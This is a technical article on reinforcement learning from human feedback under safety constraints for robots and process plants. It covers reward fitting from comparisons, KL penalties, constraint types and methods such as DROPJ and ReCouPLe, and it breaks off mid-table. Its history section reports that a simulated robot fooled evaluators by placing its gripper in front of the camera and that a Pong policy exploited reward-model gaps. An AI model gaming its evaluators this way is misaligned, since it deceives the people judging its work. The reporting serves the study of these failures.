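# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with safety constraints in physical control systems

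## Background: human feedback, physical control and kinds of safety limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a decision-making system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score that an engineer wrote in advance. Researchers first developed it for control problems, although it is now better known for training chatbots. It can train the controller of a robot arm, a car or a chemical reactor. Some limits on these machines, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance from a person, must hold at every moment, however much people like the rest of the behaviour, and RLHF alone does not ensure that they do.

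### A controller and its vocabulary

In one type of chemical reactor, raw material reacts in a stirred tank to form a product and gives off heat, which cold water carries away through a jacket around the tank. A feedback controller reads the sensors, sets the valves, and repeats this at fixed intervals. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified process of this kind to introduce reinforcement learning to chemical engineers.

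The state is the tank's temperature and reactant concentration at one moment. The action is a pair of valve settings, one for coolant and one for feed. The dynamics determine how the present state and action lead to the next state, usually with some randomness. In an example from Bloor and colleagues, a high coolant flow takes the process from medium to low temperature with probability 0.9, and a disturbance leaves it at medium with probability 0.1. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. A simple policy might open the coolant valve whenever the temperature passes 80 °C, while a learned policy is often a neural network. The reward is a number that grades each step, such as one point for every minute within two degrees of the target. Process engineers more often use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. An episode is one complete run, which here is one batch.

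Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected total reward over an episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that concentrates on language models, illustrates this with a household thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off more or less at random, making the room's temperature swing wildly. Such swings make a living room less comfortable, but they could destroy the tank.

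### Training on judgements

RLHF learns the reward from human feedback instead of using one written by hand. The engineer starts from a reference policy, which is a controller that people already trust. For the tank, this could be a copy of the existing controller or a network trained on records of skilled operators' actions. The procedure then has three steps.

1. People compare. The engineer cuts recorded behaviour into short segments, shows them to people in pairs and asks which of the two is better.
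2. The engineer fits a reward model, a network that scores states and actions so that the segments people preferred receive the higher totals. The usual statistical assumption behind the fit is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between the two totals.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm optimises the policy against the reward model, starting from the reference policy and paying a charge, the KL penalty, for moving away from it.

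The charge is there because the comparisons cover only a limited range of behaviour, and the reward model's scores mean little outside it.

A control engineer might want human feedback because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Suppose that running the tank hotter gives more product today but fouls the cooling jacket sooner. An operator can often look at the charts of two runs and say which was better. It is much harder to specify how many kilograms of product a given amount of fouling is worth, and the answer may depend on outstanding orders and the date of the next shutdown. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) reports that, in practice, system owners frequently lack a clear picture of what they want to optimise, and that once a learner improves one measure, they discover others it must also maintain.

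Kaufmann, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Cyber-Physical Systems*, make the fullest case for using the method in machines that computers control. They observe that reinforcement learning had its great successes in games, where the goal is well defined and easy to score, while real tasks have vague, subjective goals that involve trade-offs. In driving, the objective combines travel time, fuel use and safety with how the passenger feels, and the right balance can change with the time of day or the passenger's mood. People can convey such a balance by example. If the sensors provide enough information, the reward model can also adjust the balance to the context. For example, the car could drive differently when a cabin camera detects a child on board.

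Kaufmann and colleagues' second argument concerns the effort and danger of collecting the judgements. They propose first training a network on unlabelled recordings to predict how the machine will respond to an action. This should reduce the number of comparisons people have to make. It also lets the engineer generate imaginary segments for people to judge, including dangerous ones that nobody would want to carry out on the real machine. They offer this as a position and report no experiments of their own. Imagined near-accidents are informative only to the extent that the model predicts real ones accurately, and recordings of those are scarce. They also described real-world applications of reinforcement learning at the time as sparse.

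In the driving example, safety is one of several objectives, alongside fuel use and comfort. A single learned reward weights these objectives against each other, so a large enough gain in one can make up for a loss in another. An engineer wants this kind of trade-off between fuel use and comfort, but does not want gains elsewhere to make up for exceeding the temperature above which a tank may burst.

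### From simulated robots to language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback predates its use in chatbots. Lambert traces it to TAMER, in which a person scored an agent's actions one at a time and a reward model learned from the scores. By 2012, other researchers were using comparisons as feedback, in small problems with hand-chosen features.

The modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), which combined human comparisons with deep neural networks and tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per choice. On the robot tasks, about 700 comparisons brought performance close to that of training on the true reward. The Atari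 games needed thousands of comparisons, and the results were more mixed.

The best-known demonstration was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function. Training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. The same account describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera. The evaluators approved, although the robot only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

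The appendix of the 2017 paper describes two changes to the standard simulated robot tasks that would matter on a real machine. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques because a person watching a video cannot see torque. They also stopped ending the episode when the robot fell over or left a permitted range, because doing so would give away information about the task, and instead used a penalty for the policy to learn from. Both choices were reasonable in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. On hardware, nothing would protect the motor from large torques, which cause much of its wear, and the robot would have to fall to learn not to.

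The 2017 method had no reference policy. Training began from a random network, and the researchers kept the reward model accurate by collecting new comparisons as the behaviour changed. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy sometimes exploited gaps in the reward model. In the game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which applied the method to text, started from a pretrained language model whose behaviour was worth preserving. It added a penalty for moving away from that model, borrowed from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. The three-step recipe that engineers now bring back to robots and plants therefore took its final shape on language models, where a bad output during training causes no physical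 damage.

### Two questions about a limit

Bloor and colleagues classify safety requirements by whether a limit applies on average or at every step, and by whether it applies while the policy is still learning or only once training is finished. For example, a requirement that a tank must not exceed 90 °C leaves both of these unspecified.

| | During training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Time above 90 °C, averaged over the training batches, stays within a budget | The finished policy keeps its average time above 90 °C within a budget |
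| At every step | No batch exceeds 90 °C, including the batches in which the policy experiments | The finished policy never exceeds 90 °C |

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the tank is above 90 °C in minute $t$, and 0 otherwise. An average-cost constraint limits the expected total over an episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \kappa .$$

A hard constraint requires $c_t = 0$ for every $t$, which is much stricter than limiting the average. With a budget $\kappa$ of one minute per batch, a policy that stays within the limit for 99 batches and exceeds it for 100 minutes in the hundredth averages exactly one minute per batch. It therefore satisfies the average constraint, even if the hundredth batch destroys the tank.

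Engineers also use an intermediate version, the chance constraint, which requires the state to be within its limits at each step with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is equivalent to the hard constraint only when $\delta = 0$. In a ten-hour batch with one check a minute, a $\delta$ of one in a thousand allows 0.6 violations per batch on average.

According to Bloor and colleagues, process plants typically need limits that hold at every step, both during training and afterwards (the bottom row of the table, in both columns). Most standard methods for reinforcement learning under constraints only limit the finished policy's average behaviour, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. This is a judgement about the field rather than a count of plants, and it probably does not apply equally to every limit on a plant. For example, a purity target can reasonably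 be a daily average when the product goes into one large vessel. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues allow that some operators will accept small violations in return for a large gain. For temperature and pressure in a vessel that can rupture, the stricter requirement seems clearly right.

The training column is easy to overlook because much research takes place in simulators, where a policy can violate a limit repeatedly and then behave well on the real machine. This approach requires a good simulator, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues reported is rarely available. They also noted that violations rarely appear in the logs of a working system, and that operators often take the limits so much for granted that they never state them. A policy trained on such logs has many examples of staying inside the limit but almost none that show where the limit is.

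### What differs from generating text

Lambert points out that the usual language-model setting has no dynamics. Training draws a prompt from a dataset, the model writes a reply, the reward model gives the whole reply one score, and the next prompt does not depend on that reply. In the tank, each valve setting affects the state in which the controller makes its next choice. The reaction also runs faster as it gets hotter, so there can be a temperature below 90 °C from which even full cooling no longer prevents the tank from passing 90 °C. An action can therefore make passing the limit unavoidable while every reading is still within limits. This contrast with text is weaker now that language models carry out long tasks with tools, where one step does affect the next, but it holds for the setting in which most RLHF methods were developed.

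Physical damage also cannot be undone, whereas an operator can discard a language model's bad reply and ask for another. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that almost any physical system can destroy or degrade itself and its surroundings. They list temperature, contact forces and moving obstacles among the things safety limits should cover.

Physical systems also differ in how much time they allow for each decision. Controllers for building heating may have minutes, and those for tanks often have similar leeway, but robots need decisions much faster. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The model has 3 billion parameters and a target rate of 50 actions a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, yet on a high-end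 graphics card it takes 46 milliseconds to process its inputs before it begins to generate an action. A 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had tuned for speed needed 321 milliseconds, or 16 control steps at the same rate. The common remedy is to have the network output a short sequence of actions at once and the robot carry out part of it before the network runs again, which means the robot acts on old information in the meantime.

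General-purpose models widen the gap. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews evaluations from 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 issued low-level robot commands directly. Such models take seconds to make a decision, while contact and slip change the situation within milliseconds. A faster layer below the model has to enforce any limit that must hold while the model is deciding.

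### Where judgement and limits enter the loop

Human judgement or a safety limit can enter this loop in several places. People compare segments, and their comparisons train the reward model. People also choose the controller or the demonstrations that training starts from, which determine the reference policy, and the KL penalty penalises departures from that policy. People can also mark behaviour as unsafe, so that the engineer can fit a separate cost model and train the policy to keep the expected cost under a budget.

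The last place for a safety limit is between the policy and the machine, while the machine runs. A safety filter there passes safe actions and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. A person with a stop button can do the same job, though Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, judge the human labour prohibitive for complex applications. The reward model, the reference policy and the cost model all shape the policy during training, and only a check at run time can stop a particular action before it reaches the machine. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that a machine may have a watchdog controller that takes over when the learned policy breaks a limit, but they hold that the policy should not rely on it.

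## Learning a reward from comparisons of physical behaviour

To collect comparisons, the engineer runs the controller, stores each trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions in one run) and cuts it into segments, usually of equal length. A person then compares two segments as short video clips. The engineer stores the result in a database as a triple of the two segments and a label $\mu$, which is 1 if the person preferred the first, 0 if they preferred the second and 0.5 if they found them equally good. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues also let people call a pair incomparable, and left those pairs out of the database.

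The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because the comparisons were more consistent. On the simulated robots, a network that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

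### Fitting the reward model

The reward model $\hat r$ gives each step a score. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of these scores over the two segments. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person prefers the first segment with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}} .$$

If the person chose the first segment, the model gave that answer probability $P$, and if they chose the second, $1-P$. Both cases fit into the single expression $P^{\mu}(1-P)^{1-\mu}$. The best reward model is the one that makes the whole set of answers most probable. Assuming that the answers are independent, the engineer multiplies these expressions over all pairs, takes the logarithm to turn the product into a sum, and reverses the sign to get a quantity to minimise:

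$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu \log P + (1-\mu)\log(1-P)\big] .$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. A tie, with $\mu = 0.5$, counts as half an answer each way.

Suppose the model gives two segments total rewards of 3 and 1. The difference is 2, so $P = 1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the person preferred the first segment and 2.13 if they preferred the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is $P-\mu$, which is −0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so the unexpected answer changes the network about seven times as strongly.

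A single wrong answer on an obvious pair can badly distort the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of either answer below 0.95 however large the difference in estimated reward. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

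### What comparisons leave open

Adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change the difference between the totals of two segments of equal length. With 50 steps per segment and 10 added to each step, the totals of 3 and 1 become 503 and 501, and $P$ is still 0.88. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the constant, however many are collected. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero for this reason, so a reward of zero meant only that a step was typical of recent behaviour. Even in a set of recordings where every run was dangerous, some steps would score above zero. An engineer cannot use such a score to set an alarm level, because no particular value marks a step as unsafe.

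*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether this ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A constant added to the reward passes this test when the reward is used to find the best policy in a task that never ends. Adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

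The proof requires $\Phi$ to be zero in states where the task ends, and a constant shift breaks that condition. For example, if a walking robot's run stops when it falls and the constant makes every step's reward negative, the best policy may be to fall at once. If the constant makes every step's reward positive, the robot may do better by standing still than by finishing its task.

The size of the differences in fitted reward is also a poor guide to danger, because it reflects how consistently people answer. Suppose people prefer clean driving to scraping a bumper 99 times in 100, and also prefer it to hitting a pedestrian 99 times in 100. The fitted difference is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ in both cases. Comparing the scrape directly with hitting the pedestrian would separate their rewards, but the gap would again depend on how consistently people choose, and hardly at all on how much worse it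 is to hit the pedestrian.

A label for a whole segment also doesn't show which steps were responsible for it. If a car drives well for 15 steps and then slides onto the grass for 5, the loss depends only on the segment's total reward, so a small penalty on all 20 steps fits the label as well as a large penalty on the last 5. Comparisons involving other segments are needed to distinguish these explanations, and sometimes they cannot. In the stirred tank example, operators would reject segments in which the tank overheats, and in most of those segments the controller has the coolant valve fully open to bring the temperature down. A reward model could learn from them to penalise full cooling.

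Shorter segments make it easier to tell which steps determined a person's preference, but Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result with single frames. A bioreactor experiment, described under process plants, also varies the segment length. Labelling every step removes the need to infer which steps mattered, but it requires many more answers.

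### Asking about behaviour that never took place

The reward model needs examples of dangerous states to score them correctly, but recording those examples on the real machine means putting it into those states. People can instead judge behaviour simulated in a world model, as Kaufmann and colleagues also propose. A world model is a network trained on recordings to predict the machine's sensor readings or camera images after a given action.

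Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which searches the world model for trajectories worth asking the user about. It looks for behaviour on which several reward models disagree, behaviour with a very high predicted reward (where the reward model may be wrong in a way that a policy would exploit), behaviour with a very low predicted reward, and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

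In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. During training it started far from the trap, so methods that only asked users about real behaviour never learned that the trap existed. When the agent later started near it, those methods failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, which asked about invented behaviour, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. However, the users were programs that knew the right answers, and the researchers had designed the task as a sanity check in which they expected freely invented queries to do better. The world model was also learned from random exploration, which could be dangerous on a real machine.

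In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced both the programs and the random exploration with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying not to fall off its edge, and the researchers trained the world model on recordings of this exploration. Contractors spent another 10 hours labelling clips by drawing a curve over each one to show how good every moment was. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples in the arena on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning.

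ReQueST reduced unsafe events in training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining events were all mistakes by the contractors. Removing the contractors' falls from the data did not significantly affect the agent's safety afterwards. This is encouraging because ordinary recordings might be enough for machines that people already operate safely. But most of the human effort went into the world model, and Rahtz and colleagues say it is hard to tell how the 160 hours would carry over to a real task such as loading a dishwasher.

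### DROPJ: preferences with a safety reason

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (July 2026) described DROPJ, a four-step method that reduces the resources such queries require and asks about safety directly. They tested it on a car-racing video game, using the game itself in place of the real world.

1. Train a world model on recorded trajectories. For the basic game this took 600 recorded episodes and about ten hours on one graphics card.
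2. Let a person play inside the world model, driving onto the grass on purpose as well as staying on the road. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each were enough.
3. Cut the simulated drives into 20-step segments and show them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe, and gives a preference only if both are. Fit the reward model to the answers with the cross-entropy loss.
4. Drive the real car by model predictive control. The planner simulates many random action sequences in the world model, carries out the first part of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

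The safety answers change the label. The table below lists the labels used in the main experiments, and its last column gives the difference in total reward that minimises the loss for that pair, $\ln(\mu/(1-\mu))$.

| First clip | Second clip | Preference | Label $\mu$ | Best-fitting difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | – | 1 | No upper limit |
| Unsafe | Safe | – | 0 | No lower limit |
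| Unsafe | Unsafe | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 | 0 |

A preference for the faster of two safe drives thus pulls the totals only 1.1 apart, while a safety answer keeps pushing them further apart. Safety answers therefore have a stronger effect during training, but this sets no bound on what the finished policy will do, although Kazantzidis and colleagues present it as a theorem that the learned reward puts safety first. The table also always counts two unsafe clips as equal, so the basic version has no way to label one wheel on the kerb as better than a spin into the field.

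The researchers compared ReQueST with three variants of their own method to see which component helped. The times below are for the best model from each.

| Method | Source of the clips | Time to make the clips | Feedback | Answers | Time answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Search by computer | 242 min of computation | Label per step | 3,675 | 102 min |
| DROS | Person plays | 5 min of play | Label per step | 2,205 | 61 min |
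| DROP | Person plays | 5 min of play | Preference | 500 | 59 min |
| DROPJ | Person plays | 5 min of play | Preference and safety | 500 | 66 min |

The clearest gain over ReQueST is a shorter wait for the user, since ReQueST's search took more than three minutes for each 50-step clip. Evidence that clips from a human player also improve driving is weaker. Over ten test drives per method, DROS scored higher than ReQueST (p = 0.06), but the two did not differ in time spent on the grass. Preferences raised the score further but did not clearly make the car safer. The safety question did make it safer, as DROPJ spent significantly less time on the grass than DROP (p = 0.004) and than a version of DROP that allowed ties (p = 0.02). DROPJ also scored significantly lower than the version with ties (p = 0.006), because the car slowed down for bends. For comparison, a standard algorithm with access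 to the game's true score drove about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

One person provided the main set of labels. A second person relabelled the DROPJ pairs, and training on those labels produced a car with a similar score that never touched the grass in testing. Among the pairs both people labelled, they disagreed on about 2% of those that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. The method still worked well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the labels on harmless pairs, but it failed when more than 15% of the labels on safety-critical pairs were wrong.

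This safety gain depends entirely on an imperfect learned simulator, which DROPJ uses both to produce the clips and to plan every action. Both labellers skipped 172 of 600 pairs, partly because the simulated pictures contained things that made no sense. With 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, the car still drove surprisingly well, but with 10 it could barely drive. Kazantzidis and colleagues count no unsafe steps in training because the learning agent never interacts with the real game. However, their recordings included some deliberate unsafe driving, and for a real vehicle someone would have to collect such data or find it in records of past accidents.

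The missing zero point also affects the planner. If all of its candidate plans leave the road, it carries out the least bad one, since no reward value is set as the point at which to stop. This leads to trade-offs in a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars. Giving potholes slightly less weight than grass produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes, and reversing the weights did the opposite. DROPJ covers reward learning and planning, without a reference policy or a safety filter, and names a laboratory robot as a next step.

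### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

DROPJ still drove competitively when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but it drove much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned "grey is good, green is bad", which matched every answer people had given. A car that encounters snow or a newly painted yard would face the same problem.

Suppose a person always prefers the robot to pick up the larger of two boxes, and in every clip the larger box is red. The reward model can fit all the person's answers using only colour. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, address this problem by also asking for a reason in words. The reason "because the box is larger" rules out colour as the explanation, if the training procedure can use it.

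Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the sentence into a vector $\psi$ with a pretrained language model, and the trajectory into a vector $\phi$ with a network that it trains. It then splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel .$$

Each part contributes to the reward. The training loss requires the part along the reason to explain the person's choice by itself. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both trajectories, so that colour cannot decide the comparison.

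The researchers trained reward models on camera images from simulated tasks, then tested them with the colours swapped. For picking up the larger cube, an ordinary reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly before the swap and 17% after it, well below chance. After the swap, the stricter version of ReCouPLe reached 71% when trained on two tasks and 96% when trained on four. Some of that improvement came from the variety of tasks, since the larger cube was blue in half of the four, and an ordinary model trained on the same four tasks reached 53%. In a version without images, attaching reasons to only a quarter of the pairs still gave 78%, compared with 54% for an ordinary model trained on the picking task alone.

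A program generated the preferences and the reasons, and in the cube tasks the reasons were always correct. People may name the wrong cause or only one of several. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be noisy or expensive. The experiments test the reward model and policies trained from it on recorded data, and they were run in simulation without safety limits.

### General-purpose reward models and what a camera misses

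Collecting new comparisons for every task is slow, and several groups now train one reward model for many robots. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward model on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The reward model takes a video and a written instruction, and estimates for each frame how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and whether it is complete. The training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people, and include many failed attempts.

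Failed attempts are hard to use because it is hard to judge how much progress each one made. Liang and colleagues instead used comparisons that need no new human labels. They paired a successful attempt with a failed one, a video of the right task with a video of a different one, and a normal video with the same video partly run backwards. They trained a network to pick the better of each pair and used successful demonstrations to teach it a progress scale. This scale has a fixed zero, which comparisons alone don't provide, but it measures only progress, and a robot can be 90% of the way through a task when it is about to hit someone.

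The comparisons helped. On 976 new trajectories from three institutions, the researchers measured how well the final reward ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is chance. Training on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and also adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64. The best earlier reward model scored 0.50.

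Robometer also supplied the reward for fine-tuning policies on real robots. A robot arm that started from a pretrained vision-language-action model improved from 20% to 85% success on a simple task within 45 minutes, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With the rival reward model, it reached 55% and 20%. The arm also learned to avoid some collisions that the original policy had caused, and people stepped in only to reset the scene. However, Robometer enforced no limit on what the arm did while it was learning.

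Robometer had mixed success as a failure detector. On 100 recorded attempts across seven tasks, its average F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean catching every failure without a false alarm. Scores ranged from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana. About half the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and an alarm based on lost progress comes too late for those.

Liang and colleagues point out that the model has no access to contact forces or grip stability, and may miss a failure until it becomes visible. A gripper that is about to crack a glass can look the same as one that is holding it properly. Human judges who see only the video have the same difficulty, which is why Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty for large motor torques. Showing force or temperature readings next to the video would help.

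It would not help when there is no visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous and there are few near-misses to label. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalises to porcelain. Robometer was not trained to predict safety-critical states. Liang and colleagues propose adding a separate output trained on safety labels, which would amount to a learned cost model.

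## Fine-tuning a controller while keeping it close to a reference policy

The KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned policy close to the behaviour that people judged, where the reward model is reliable. In robotics, it often also preserves the policy's ability to do its original task. People may have compared segments only on a new preference, such as where the arm should not go, in which case the learned reward contains nothing about that task.

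### The objective and its solution

Suppose first that the controller makes a single decision. It picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, while the reference policy would pick it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$. Fine-tuning maximises the expected learned reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} .$$

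The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the reward, which gives $\hat r(a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting that into the objective leaves

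$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) .$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula using calculus. The result is older than RLHF, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) traces it to work by Peters and colleagues in 2010.

The table applies the formula to a feed valve with three settings. The reference policy nearly always chooses low feed, and the learned reward favours high feed.

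| Feed | Learned reward | Reference policy | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 90% | 88% | 74% | 0.4% |
| Medium | 1 | 9% | 11% | 20% | 6% |
| High | 2 | 1% | 1.5% | 6% | 94% |
| KL divergence (nats) | – | 0 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 4.2 |

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the resulting policy, because the constant cancels against $Z$. Comparisons leave this constant undetermined, but that does not matter in a single decision. The scale of the reward does matter, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a weight of 0.1 in one experiment cannot be compared with 0.1 in another. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, but a rare action can become almost certain if its learned reward is high enough. This is one reason the penalty does not enforce a safety limit.

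### When one decision leads to the next

When actions also affect later states, the solution keeps its form at every state $s$, but the immediate reward gives way to a value $Q$ that includes the future:

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta} .$$

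Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward, and $V(s')$ is the highest achievable total of reward minus KL penalties from the next state onwards. If an action leads to a temperature where the controller can earn reward only with unusual valve settings, the later penalties lower that action's value.

Engineers cannot compute $Q$ exactly for a real machine, so they estimate it from experience. Some methods also simplify it. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) defines $Q$ from future reward alone and penalizes divergence from the reference policy only in the current decision. For language models, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) keeps the penalty on future divergence and uses it to set how much credit each token receives.

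The KL penalty also depends on the reference policy's spread. If both policies draw a one-dimensional action from Gaussians of equal width $\sigma$, their KL divergence is the squared distance between the two means divided by $2\sigma^2$. Moving the mean by 0.1 adds 0.5 nats when $\sigma = 0.1$, and 50 nats when $\sigma = 0.01$. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by fixing a reference policy's mean actions, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and shrinking only its spread. The penalty and its gradients exploded, and training became unstable. A reference policy can therefore have too little spread to be useful, even when its average action is good.

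### Diffusion policies

Many robot policies now generate actions by diffusion. A diffusion policy starts with a random action sequence and removes the noise over $K$ steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise from the current sequence and the robot's observations. The policy uses this prediction to correct the sequence, then draws the next, slightly cleaner sequence from a Gaussian centred on the result. The robot carries out the final sequence.

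A diffusion policy can represent several ways of doing a task. If demonstrators pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a single Gaussian fitted to their actions would centre on the obstacle. A diffusion policy can learn both routes and avoid the obstacle.

The drawback is that the KL penalty needs the probability of the final action sequence, which is hard to calculate because many noise paths can end in the same sequence. The individual steps are ordinary Gaussians, so researchers treat each denoising step as a decision in its own right and let the reward arrive after the last one. *REFINE-DP* (2026) uses this approach to fine-tune a humanoid robot's motion planner in simulation. For the penalty, they use an upper bound. With $S$ for the observations and $A^k$ for the action sequence when $k$ denoising steps remain,

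$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(A^0|S)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A^0|S)\big) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(A^{k-1}|A^k,S)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A^{k-1}|A^k,S)\big)\Big] .$$

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between complete denoising paths. Both policies start from the same kind of noise, so the starting point adds nothing, and the total is the sum of the divergences at the later steps. The action is the end of the path, and ignoring the earlier steps cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart. Penalising the sum therefore also limits the divergence between the actions. The penalty can be larger than necessary, because it also applies to policies that produce the same actions by different denoising paths.

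### FDPP: a new preference on top of an old skill

In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) combined this penalty with a reward model learned from comparisons. They first trained diffusion policies on human demonstrations of two simulated tasks. In Push-T, a round tool guided by camera images pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In the stacking task, a seven-joint arm places one block on another.

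They then introduced preferences that the demonstrations did not reflect. In Push-T, the tool should stay out of a zone in the lower right of the workspace. In stacking, one preference was for the blocks' centres to be close together, and another was for the blocks to line up. For each reward model, a person labelled 1,024 pairs of single states rather than longer segments. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the policy on the learned reward with the KL penalty.

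| Task and preference | Change in the preferred feature | Success before | Success after |
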